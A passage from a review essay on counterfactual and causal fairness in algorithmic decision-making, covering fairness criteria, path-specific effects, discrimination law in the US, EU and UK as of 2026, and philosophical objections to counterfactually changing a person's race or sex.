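Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to equal rates across groups. They first claim that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity. By definition, such a model's outputs for people in group 1 have the same distribution as the outputs those people would have had in group 0. If background factors have the same distribution in both groups, this is also the distribution of outputs that group 0 actually receives, so the two groups' rates are equal. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for a model of university admissions in which sex and admission have no hidden common cause.

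The proof depends on its assumption about background factors. For example, a model that uses the mother's race is counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's race, but its approval rates will differ between groups. The claim also fails for versions of the criterion that permit some effects of the protected attribute and forbid others. Silva accepts the claim for the basic version, in a graph like the one in the red car example.

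Rosenblatt and Witter's converse claim, that any model satisfying demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a "trivial" modification, is much more doubtful. Suppose a lender approves the most creditworthy 30% of group 0 and picks 30% of group 1 by lottery. This satisfies demographic parity, but a strong applicant from group 0 who was certain of approval would have had only a 30% chance in group 1. The modification is to declare the model's output to be the background factor. Background factors do not change with group, so now the output does not either. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that this works because they can choose the causal model themselves. Silva objects that calling a computed number a cause does not show what would have happened to the applicant.

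He also shows that the converse fails for a more careful lender or insurer. In the red car example, suppose a person's car colour would be U₀ in group 0 and 1 + U₁ in group 1, where U₀ and U₁ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The score X − A still has the same distribution in both groups. The driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 has U₁ = 0.5 and scores 0.5. In group 0 her score would be U₀, which has mean 0.5ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²) given her U₁. If ρ is 1, her score would be exactly 0.5 in either group, so it is fair to her. If ρ is 0.6, her counterfactual score averages 0.3 and could easily be 0.8 higher or lower. Nobody can observe a driver in both groups, so nobody can determine ρ from data. The original example uses a single U for both groups, which avoids the problem by setting ρ to 1.

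Silva is right about the logic, but Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments are still useful in practice. Rosenblatt and Witter reran the law school study and tested whether predictions differed among four groups defined by race and sex. They found no detectable difference for the knowledge model, but the difference for the residual model was far too large to be chance (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Subtracting the average effects of race and sex evidently left other differences between the groups. Silva attributes this to a wrong causal model, not to the definition of fairness, and that seems correct. Demographic parity is therefore a useful check, because if a causal model implies equal rates and the rates differ, the model is wrong. Passing the check proves little, because the lottery lender would also pass.

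Rosenblatt and Witter also tried a much simpler method, which takes each student's rank within their own group and assigns the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model in their rerun, and it passed the test for equal rates. It also kept the full model's ordering of students within each group. The causal methods, by contrast, ranked a sample of 40 Black men in very different orders. Silva replies that methods using different information should be expected to disagree, especially on data this noisy, and that there is no special reason to preserve an unfair model's ordering. However, the result for a student near an admission cut-off could depend on which causal model is used, and the data are not enough to determine which is correct.

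Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that the matching group criterion depends on how the bias entered the data. Besides demographic parity and equalized odds, they consider *calibration*, which holds when people with the same prediction have the same rate of actual outcomes in each group. They tested three sources of bias by adding an artificial protected attribute to a US census dataset known as Adult, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year:

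| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion | Gap in that criterion | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record one group's crimes more often | Demographic parity | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Selection by outcome | Sick people and richer people have more lab tests | Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.132 |
| Selection by features | A bank has data only on the customers it attracted | Calibration | 0.004 | 0.143 |

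In the last two rows, a counterfactually fair model has a large demographic parity gap because of selection. If a person's group and health both affect whether they enter the data, the groups in the data will differ in background factors even if the groups in the population do not.

In the same experiment, with measurement error, an ordinary model was right 82.8% of the time on the biased labels and the fair model 77.0%. On the unbiased labels, the ordinary model was right 80.3% of the time and the fair model 82.0%. Enforcing fairness therefore lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on the biased labels, which are usually the only ones a real lender or law school has, but raised it by almost two points on the unbiased labels.

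Anthis and Veitch's results depend on the strong assumption that, once a person's group is known, the features it affects give no further information about the outcome. The red car example violates this assumption because race affects car colour, but car colour also indicates aggressiveness.

### Methods without a hand-built graph

Choosing the right group criterion still requires knowing how the bias arose. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to remove that requirement by training a neural network on data from many possible causal models. They generated about 1.5 million artificial models, each with a binary protected attribute. From each model they produced a biased dataset and a fair version of the outcome, made by cutting the arrows that leave the protected attribute. The network learned to predict the fair outcome from the biased data. A user gives it a real dataset,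 marks the protected column and receives predictions without drawing a causal graph or training the network further.

FairPFN was first tested on 600 artificial datasets for which the true causal effects were known. On 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, even though some competitors used the true causal quantities. On the law school and Adult data, FairPFN reduced the average effect of race on the predictions to below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For individual law students, changing race moved the prediction by less than 0.05. For individuals in Adult, the paper's main text puts the largest change below 0.2, but a caption in the appendix gives a maximum of 0.75.

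FairPFN behaves like an ordinary model if there are several protected attributes or if another variable in the data causes the protected attribute. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race but made predictions correlate more with sex. Its results varied widely on datasets with fewer than 250 people.

The method still depends on causal assumptions, but they are now in the program that generated the artificial data, where a lender or regulator would find them harder to inspect than in a graph. Data cannot single out one set of structural equations, so the network has to favour the kinds that were common in its training. In the law school and Adult tests, the researchers also had to assume a causal graph to compute the counterfactuals they judged the network against.

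Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose something far simpler, which they call counterfactual averaging. It takes a trained model f that uses the protected attribute, runs it once with each value of that attribute, and averages the two outputs:

f̂(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

Anthis and Veitch built their fair model in the same way, weighting the two outputs by group size, but proved it fair only under their assumption about features. Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on Adult and two other standard datasets, COMPAS (on reoffending) and German Credit. With logistic regression, the gap in favourable predictions between the sexes in Adult fell from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.3%. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points.

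This is probably because the method changes the protected attribute but leaves everything it has affected unchanged. In the invented town, averaging over race gives default rates under intervention of 10% in the west and 12% in the east, but a lender with an 11% threshold would still refuse everyone in the east.

The method does harm in the red car example. The insurer's fair score was X − A, where subtracting A corrected for the effect of race on car colour. Averaging this score over A = 0 and A = 1 gives X − 0.5, which removes the correction. The driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 now scores 1, but would have scored 0 in group 0. The group averages differ by 1, compared with 0.8 for the blind score and 0 before the averaging.

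Consistent with this, Robertson and colleagues compared this kind of averaging with a version that also changes the other features to their counterfactual values, and found that the two gave nearly identical predictions when the protected attribute affected only the outcome. When the attribute acted through other features, the predictions typically differed by about 0.08.

Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that they use the word "counterfactual" without a causal model, and that indirect effects can remain. However, they replace counterfactual fairness with the condition f(x, 0) = f(x, 1), which every blind model meets automatically. They also state that the equalized odds gap after averaging is at most half the average change in output when the attribute flips, and suggest that firms use this bound to certify a model as fair. For the invented lender the bound is zero, yet approval rates among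 people who would repay differ by about 60 percentage points between the groups.

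## Which causal paths count as unfair, in models and in law

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of a protected attribute on a decision, including effects that many people would accept. The usual example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) reports that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, but that the rates within each department were about the same. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues note that, after adjustment for department, women did slightly better than men.

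In the causal graph, sex (A) can affect admission (D) directly or through the choice of department (W):

A → D

A → W → D

Whether Berkeley discriminated therefore depends on whether the path through the department counts as unfair.

### Resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only the direct arrow from sex to admission can be unfair. Otherwise, both the direct arrow and the path through department choice are unfair.

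Unreviewed causal paths are presumed unfair under the sceptical viewpoint and fair under the benevolent one. Suppose an employer's reviewers have labelled home address a proxy and exam results a resolving variable, but have never considered the vocabulary in an applicant's cover letter, which race may also affect. Under both viewpoints, the path through address is unfair and the path through exam results is fair, but the path through vocabulary is unfair only under the sceptical viewpoint. For a model with hundreds of inputs that nobody has reviewed, the choice of viewpoint therefore determines whether most paths count as unfair.

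Under the sceptical definition with no resolving variables, the attribute must have no effect on the decision, which is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the definition becomes a causal counterpart of equalized odds. Both differ from their statistical versions because group membership and the decision can still correlate through a common cause.

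The labels also determine how to repair a model. In the earlier linear example, a lender's risk score was twice an applicant's debt, X = aA + 0.5P + N, where A is race, P is neighbourhood deprivation and N is everything else. The same equations lead to three different repairs:

| How reviewers treat the neighbourhood | Repaired score | Effect of race that remains |
|---|---|---|
| As a proxy, all else allowed | 2(X − 0.5P) = 2(aA + N) | All except the part through the neighbourhood |
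| As resolving, all else suspect | 2(X − aA) = 2(0.5P + N) | Only the part through the neighbourhood |
| As suspect, like everything else | 2(X − aA − 0.5P) = 2N | None |

The repair in each of the first two rows removes exactly what the repair in the other keeps. The repairs in the last two rows also require the lender to know each applicant's race, which US lenders are usually not allowed to ask about.

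### Why observed data cannot settle the matter

Even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, it may not be possible to tell from records of past decisions whether a model is fair. Suppose a university accepts department choice as resolving, and its admissions model uses a record of whether each applicant took an advanced maths course. One possibility is that more men choose science, and science departments then require their applicants to take the course. Sex then affects the record only through department choice, so the model has no unresolved discrimination. Another possibility is that schools steer girls away from the course, and only people who have taken it may apply to science. Sex then affects the record without passing through department choice, so the model does have unresolved discrimination. In both cases, all science applicants took the course and nobody else did,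 so every count of sex, course, department and admission can be the same.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion computed from the full joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features and the true outcome can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even if the analyst has labelled the resolving variables. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The proof uses two graphs from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, which can produce identical data although only one contains an unresolved path.

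The qualifier "in general" is needed because the two graphs produce the same data only by a numerical coincidence, such as the perfect match between course and department. If some science applicants had skipped the course, the two graphs would usually produce different data. Among applicants to the same department, sex would help predict who took the course if schools steered girls away from it, but not if departments required it.

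Analysts often rule out such coincidences by an assumption called *faithfulness*. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors, and their own repair of a proxy makes two effects cancel exactly. The theorem also limits only what can be learned from statistics, and anyone at the university could find out whether applicants took the course before or after choosing a department.

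### Measuring the effect along each path

Once reviewers have decided which paths they object to, they can measure how much those paths contribute to a disparity. A *path-specific effect* is the difference between the outcome when the attribute is 1 along the chosen paths and 0 along all others, and the outcome when it is 0 everywhere. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed in 2018 that a fair model should keep this effect small for the paths people consider unfair. Silvia Chiappa's version, published in 2019, requires that the decision about an individual stay the same if the attribute changes only along those paths.

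Binkyte and colleagues imagine an employer whose hiring decisions depend on applicants' addresses and records of community service. Applicants' political beliefs affect both. To add numbers, suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of a job, plus 10 percentage points for living in a favoured district and 30 points for community service. Among conservatives, 60% live in the district and 50% have done community service, compared with 20% and 30% of liberals. The path through the address then contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to the hiring gap between the two groups, and the path through community service contributes 0.2 × 30 = 6. Binkyte and colleagues call the address a proxy and community service an *explaining variable*, which an employer could justify using. On that view, 4 of the 10 points are discriminatory.

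A coarser method needs less detail about the causal graph. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) sort variables into those the protected attribute may affect and those that only correlate with it. They then split the observed gap between groups into direct, indirect and *spurious* effects. A spurious effect comes from variables such as age, which may differ between groups even though group membership does not cause the difference.

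For example, suppose a university admits 10% of women under 25 who apply to arts departments. Being a man adds 3 percentage points to an applicant's chance, applying to a science department adds 50, and being over 25 adds 10. Among men, 70% apply to science and 40% are over 25, while the figures for women are 50% and 20%. The gap of 15 points splits as follows:

| Applicants | Admission rate | Increase over the row above |
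|---|---|---|
| Women, as they are | 37% | |
| The same women, if the committee treated them as men | 40% | 3 points (direct) |
| The same women, if they also chose departments as they would have as men | 50% | 10 points (indirect) |
| Men, as they are | 52% | 2 points (spurious) |

Nobody can observe the values in the middle two rows. To estimate them, an analyst has to assume that no hidden factor affects, say, both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

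The overall gap alone is almost no help in working out how much of it is direct and how much is indirect. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit over a Berkeley-style gap of 14 points. (This is larger than the 10 points above, probably because a popular extract of the data covers only the six largest departments.) In their true model, everyone has a 10% chance of admission in arts and an 80% chance in science, and 70% of men apply to science compared with 50% of women. The plaintiffs' experts present a model in which the committee admits 10% of women and 24% of men in every department. Both models produce a 14-point gap, but it is entirely indirect in the first and entirely direct in the second. Here, unlike in the maths course example, a table of admissions by department would show that the experts' model is false.

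The split between direct and indirect effects can also be ambiguous when the causes interact. Suppose the committee admits 30% of men who apply to science and 10% of everyone else. The gap is again 14 points. If we first assume the committee treats women as men, women's admission rate rises by 10 points, and changing their departments to match men's then adds 4. If we change their departments first, their rate stays the same, because women have a 10% chance in every department, so all 14 points are direct. With Binkyte and colleagues' formulas, which measure both effects from the women's actual situation, the direct effect is 10 points and the indirect effect is 0, leaving 4 points unexplained. Two honest expert witnesses could therefore give a court different answers from the same graph and data.

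### Who decides which paths are fair

These calculations can't show whether a path is acceptable. In Plečko and Bareinboim's version of the Berkeley admissions example, women apply to science less often because of "various societal pressures". An admissions committee might fairly reply that it did not create those pressures. That reply is weaker for the university as a whole, which decides how many places each department offers.

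Treating a variable as resolving can also excuse earlier discrimination. Binkyte and colleagues hold that a path with several intermediate steps is justifiable if at least one of them is an explaining variable, and Kilbertus and colleagues' definition has the same consequence. Suppose a city underfunds schools in Black neighbourhoods, which lowers their pupils' exam marks. If a college treats marks as a resolving variable, it is allowed to pass on the whole effect of the underfunding. That may be a reasonable limit on the college's responsibility, but the arrows in a causal graph do not represent judgements about responsibility.

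Writers on causal fairness also disagree about spurious effects. Suppose wealthy applicants tend to be conservative and can afford prestigious universities. An employer that prefers those universities will then hire more conservatives. Binkyte and colleagues, who give this example, argue that it should not count as discrimination because political belief did not cause the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim, however, include such effects in disparate impact.

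This dispute matters for postcodes because papers disagree about whether the protected attribute affects them. Plečko and Bareinboim list the postcode among variables that the attribute does not affect, while Binkyte and colleagues draw an arrow from the attribute to the address, like the arrow from race to postcode in the invented town. The lender's 60-point approval gap is therefore wholly spurious under the first diagram and wholly indirect under the second. A lender that could choose the first diagram and persuade a regulator to ignore spurious effects would not have to explain any of the gap as discrimination.

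Even a causal path that everyone accepts as fair may transmit too much disparity. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company whose recruiters hired 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on these decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

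They therefore distinguish two levels of justification. Under *strong* business necessity, an accepted path may produce any disparity, while under *weak* business necessity it may produce only the disparity already present in past outcomes. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants have a PhD, and recruiters hired 60% of applicants with a PhD and 10% of those without. The PhD path then accounts for a gap of 5 percentage points in hiring rates. A system with a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted chance of being hired would hire everyone with a PhD and nobody else, which doubles the gap to 10 points. Weak necessity would limit the gap to the original 5 points.

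### Intention, effect and justification in US law

US discrimination law has two main doctrines. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, either by using it openly or by intending to disadvantage the group. *Disparate impact* means harming a group through a neutral practice without sufficient justification. In a typical employment case, a worker shows that a practice causes a disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*, which serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

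Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the direct path, and disparate impact with indirect and spurious ones. Business necessity then corresponds to a list of variables that a firm may use even if they contribute to a disparity. This mapping helps organise an audit, but it is not exact. If a lender chooses postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants, a court can find disparate treatment even though race affects the decision only indirectly. If the lender chose the same postcodes because they predicted default, its legal position would be different, but the causal graph would be the same.

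The legal question about causation also differs from the one in most fairness models. In a disparate impact case, the claimant has to show that the lender's practice caused the disparity, not that race caused anyone's postcode. This is easy to show for the invented lender, because ignoring postcode when approving people would remove the gap. Finding a less discriminatory alternative does not require a causal graph either. The claimant could point to a model based on payment history that predicts default equally well and approves the two groups at more similar rates.

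A causal graph is more helpful in judging the lender's justification. Living in the east accounts for only 2 points of the 8-point difference in default rates between the two postcodes. If the lender defends its postcode rule as a measure of the financial strain of living there, that defence covers only a quarter of the difference.

The two doctrines can also conflict. In Plečko and Bareinboim's Berkeley model, a committee could equalise the overall admission rates for men and women by adding 14 percentage points to every woman's chance of admission. It would then admit 24% of women and 10% of men in arts, and 94% of women and 80% of men in science. This would create a direct effect of sex in every department, which is disparate treatment of men.

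### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

European law distinguishes *direct* discrimination, or worse treatment on the ground of a protected characteristic, from *indirect* discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that direct discrimination does not require intention and that a firm generally cannot justify it. The EU's Court of Justice therefore ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, even though it helps to predict claims. A firm can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means.

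The use of a proxy can fall into either category. Courts have found direct discrimination where a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, but they have not set a clear threshold:

| Criterion | Characteristic | Inextricably linked? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (*Dekker*) | Sex | Yes |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry (*Maruko*) | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| State retirement age of 60 for women and 65 for men (*James v Eastleigh*) | Sex | Yes |
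| Wearing any visible religious, political or philosophical sign (*WABE*) | Religion or belief | No |
| Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of this kind (*WABE*) | Religion or belief | Probably |
| Country of birth (*Jyske Finans*) | Ethnic origin | No |

UK judges treat a proxy as direct discrimination only if it corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so the rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64. The EU court is somewhat less strict. It has held that a workplace ban on large signs of political or religious belief can be direct religious discrimination, even though a person might wear such a sign for purely political reasons.

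Weerts and colleagues turn these cases into two tests for an algorithm, borrowing terms from Tschantz. *Proxy capacity* requires an inextricable link between the input and the characteristic, which is much stricter than Tschantz's version. They conclude that the link must be deterministic, meaning that the criterion would not apply to the person if they did not have the characteristic. *Proxy use* requires that the input significantly influence the outcome and lead to less favourable treatment. A women-only gym might dismiss an employee for stealing from its changing rooms. She could enter them only because she is a woman, but she was dismissed for the theft.

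The invented lender's postcode would probably fail the capacity test, because one in five eastern residents belongs to group 0. The refused applicant's 75% chance of approval as a member of group 0 would not help her, since it is not a certainty. She would have to claim indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

Several inputs together might still reveal a protected characteristic when none does alone. If a boys' school began to admit girls in a particular year, attendance alone does not reveal a former pupil's sex, but attendance combined with being above a certain age does. Courts have yet to decide how elaborate a combination they will consider.

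Average measures of association can hide a link this strong. In the Adult census data, Weerts and colleagues found that the association between relationship status and sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because categories such as "not in family" contain many people of both sexes. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were male, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were female. Weerts and colleagues consider these two categories almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. Datta and colleagues' repaired decision tree, built from the same data, still began with relationship status. A lender that used this tree in Europe could therefore face a claim of direct discrimination if a court found the remaining influence of relationship status significant, even if that influence was small enough to satisfy the repair algorithm.

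A perfect match in the data is not enough, however. All 23 people from Laos in the dataset were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small sample, and after *Jyske Finans* a court is unlikely to accept that country of origin depends on ethnicity in the required way. Weerts and colleagues intend their tests as warning signs and caution against using them to certify that a model is lawful.

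Job applicants may also struggle to prove any of this. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, identifies the burden of proof and the uncertain status of proxies as the two main obstacles to such claims.

### The rules in late 2026

US federal policy on disparate impact has reversed. Federal agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that automated systems can correlate data with protected classes and so produce discriminatory outcomes. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department repealed its own rules without taking public comment, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026).

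Other agencies followed in 2026. In lending, the July change to Regulation B removed the "effects test", the regulation's version of disparate impact (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The Transportation Department announced the end of its disparate impact rule in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact and agreed to loosen some earlier settlements with car dealers, in a 2–0 vote.

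In hiring, the federal government has kept the doctrine but made claims harder to win. Under a June opinion from the Justice Department (2026), an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. People who challenge the practice must show that it directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller disparity. It is unclear what counts as a practice when a model combines hundreds of inputs. If claimants have to isolate a single input, they will need a causal analysis that requires access to the model. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

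However, agencies cannot repeal statutes. Berry (2026) points out in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that disparate impact is still part of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, so workers can still sue. The FTC also acknowledges that its policy does not override other federal, state or local laws. Protection in lending is less secure because the CFPB now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered disparate impact. Civil rights groups are contesting this in court, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported a second lawsuit in October.

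Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois, published the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance affirms that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful, particularly where less harmful options exist, and recommends that organisations collect data to check their practices. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) presents it as a response to federal attacks on civil rights law. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it signals that national lenders and employers cannot plan around federal policy alone.

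Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. The Act does not define "proxy", so disagreements over the word now affect what employers can do. If a proxy is any input that reveals race, an Illinois employer can hardly use zip codes at all, but if it is an input that is useful *because* it reveals race, the employer could still use them to estimate commuting times.

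In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission advises public bodies to look for proxies before relying on a model. Its guidance, *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024), lists examples including postcodes and surnames for race, donations to a religious organisation for religion, and certain benefits for disability. The guidance also describes a fraud model that gives higher risk scores to people who take days off to care for relatives. Women do more of this caring, so the model could target them unjustifiably. The guidance recommends checking whether to remove or adjust such a feature but does not explain how to decide. Removing the feature would not be enough if caring also affected other inputs, such as income.

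Checking for proxies can raise a legal problem. The EHRC warns that using proxy data to deduce someone's ethnicity or religion will usually count as processing sensitive data, which requires a specific legal basis. According to The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for an autumn 2026 event, the commission has since examined LinkedIn's tools for targeting job adverts, where attributes such as current employer or group membership may act as hidden proxies.

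The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, people harmed by a proxy have to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws, usually without seeing the model.

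## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a model

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects both need a model in which someone can change a person's race or sex and trace the consequences. In the invented town, this only requires replacing A = 1 with A = 0. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that no change to a real person corresponds to that replacement.

Discrimination is widely understood as treating a person differently from how they would have been treated if only their race or sex had been different. Phenomenal World (2019) recounts that Judea Pearl supported his causal account of discrimination with a US court ruling on how an employer would have treated a worker of another race if "everything else had been the same". A second Phenomenal World essay adds that path-specific methods still start by switching race at the top of the causal graph, then sort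 its effects into fair and unfair. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) traces the same idea to audit studies, in which researchers present employers with similar applicants who differ in a marker of race, such as a name.

### The objection

Statisticians have long had a simpler complaint, summed up in the slogan "no causation without manipulation": nobody can assign people a race as a doctor assigns a drug. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards this as a practical problem with practical solutions. (Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and easily gets a $50,000 loan without collateral or identification.) Her own objection concerns what race is. It has three steps:

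1. A counterfactual test requires an attribute that can vary while the rest of the person stays fixed.
2. Race and sex consist partly of the social facts that a causal graph draws as their effects.
3. The test therefore either changes too little to count as a change of race or sex, or changes so much that the comparison is no longer with the same person.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) describes counterfactual fairness as assuming that everything else about the person stays the same. That matches the court's wording, but Kusner and colleagues let a person's address, grades and debts change along with their race. They hold fixed only the person's background factors and the other equations in the model.

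Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, criticise causal models for assuming *modularity*, the idea that an analyst can replace one equation without altering the others. Suppose a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. Under modularity, an analyst could send all Catholics to a Saturday service at a Jewish temple, and Catholicism would otherwise remain the same religion with the same effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this relation *constitutive*. It differs from causation because a cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it, while something constituted by its parts, as a water molecule is by its atoms, does not exist separately from them.

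They argue that sex, as a social category, is similar. The Berkeley graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, but they think being treated as less suited to mathematics is part of what it is to be a woman. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from certain careers.

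The example explains well why the law protects some traits and not others, but it does not quite prove the second step. A defender of causal graphs could reply that these social patterns explain why sex matters without being part of what sex is.

The argument is also stronger against calculations that change everyone at once than against those that change one person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism. Similarly, one woman can apply to a science department without changing how committees think of science. But the earlier split of the 15-point admissions gap assumed that the committee's 3-point preference for men would stay the same if women chose science as often as men. In that case, people might stop thinking of science as male, and the preference might disappear.

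### A Black applicant with a different name, school and address

Kohler-Hausmann argues that changing a single person's race would also mean changing their personal history. She compares this to asking how many people would have ridden the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated that day. For that to happen, the election before it would have had to go differently too. Likewise, Eddie Murphy's education, speech and humour all developed while he lived as a Black man, so no one can make him white at the age of 23 and leave the rest of him as it was.

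Consider a Black woman applying for a loan. Her file does not record her race, but her name is more common among Black Americans, and her high school and address are both in the mostly Black east of town. A loan officer gives the file 42 points and approves applicants with at least 50. Suppose a name more common among white Americans would add 3 points, a school in the west of town 4, and an address there 9.

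| What the test changes | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone, which the file does not record | 42 | Refused |
| Name | 45 | Refused |
| Name and school | 49 | Refused |
| Name, school and address | 58 | Approved |

Whether a Black woman would have received the loan if she were white depends on how we describe her as a white woman. Suppose we keep her school the same. Kohler-Hausmann points out that a loan officer may still value the same diploma differently depending on who holds it, because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. Giving both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, or from a rare integrated one, would raise new questions about what the diploma signals.

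In the last row, almost everything in the file has changed. Weinberger (2023) notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that someone who had lived her whole life as a member of another race might never have applied.

Counterfactual fairness uses a comparison something like the last row, because it carries the effects of race through to school and address. The white applicant then counts as the same person only because the background factors are the same. In the invented town, two sets of equations fitted every possible observation but gave the refused applicant different chances of approval as a member of group 0, 75% and 100%. A lender cannot check which answer is correct, and if Kohler-Hausmann is right, neither is, because no fact makes any particular white resident this applicant's counterpart.

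Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by considering which theory of race a counterfactual test needs. A biological theory would allow someone to change a person's race, but they consider such theories scientifically outdated. Sceptics about race deny that it exists, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that such a category can vary separately from those relations. This doubt is the weakest part of their argument, because a constructivist can accept that an officer would have treated the same file differently under another name.

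Kasirzadeh and Smart are more persuasive when they argue that similarity is vague. Their example is Nora, a Latina who earns $40,000 and would have received a mortgage had she earned $60,000. Suppose the lender considers only income. If the most similar non-Latina Nora has the same income, the lender still refuses her. If she has the same abilities but faced fewer obstacles, she might earn $60,000 and get the mortgage. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore give developers ten sets of questions to answer before using counterfactuals, including which theory of race they have adopted, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

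Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want a different kind of diagram that maps the social practices that make up a category. Analysts would then study how the meaning of being a woman would change if, for example, people no longer associated mathematics with men. Such a diagram could help a university decide what to reform, but they do not explain how to use it to test a particular admissions model. Kohler-Hausmann's definition of discrimination has a similar gap. It requires an account of what race is and a moral theory of how people should be treated given what it is, and she leaves both to others.

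### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

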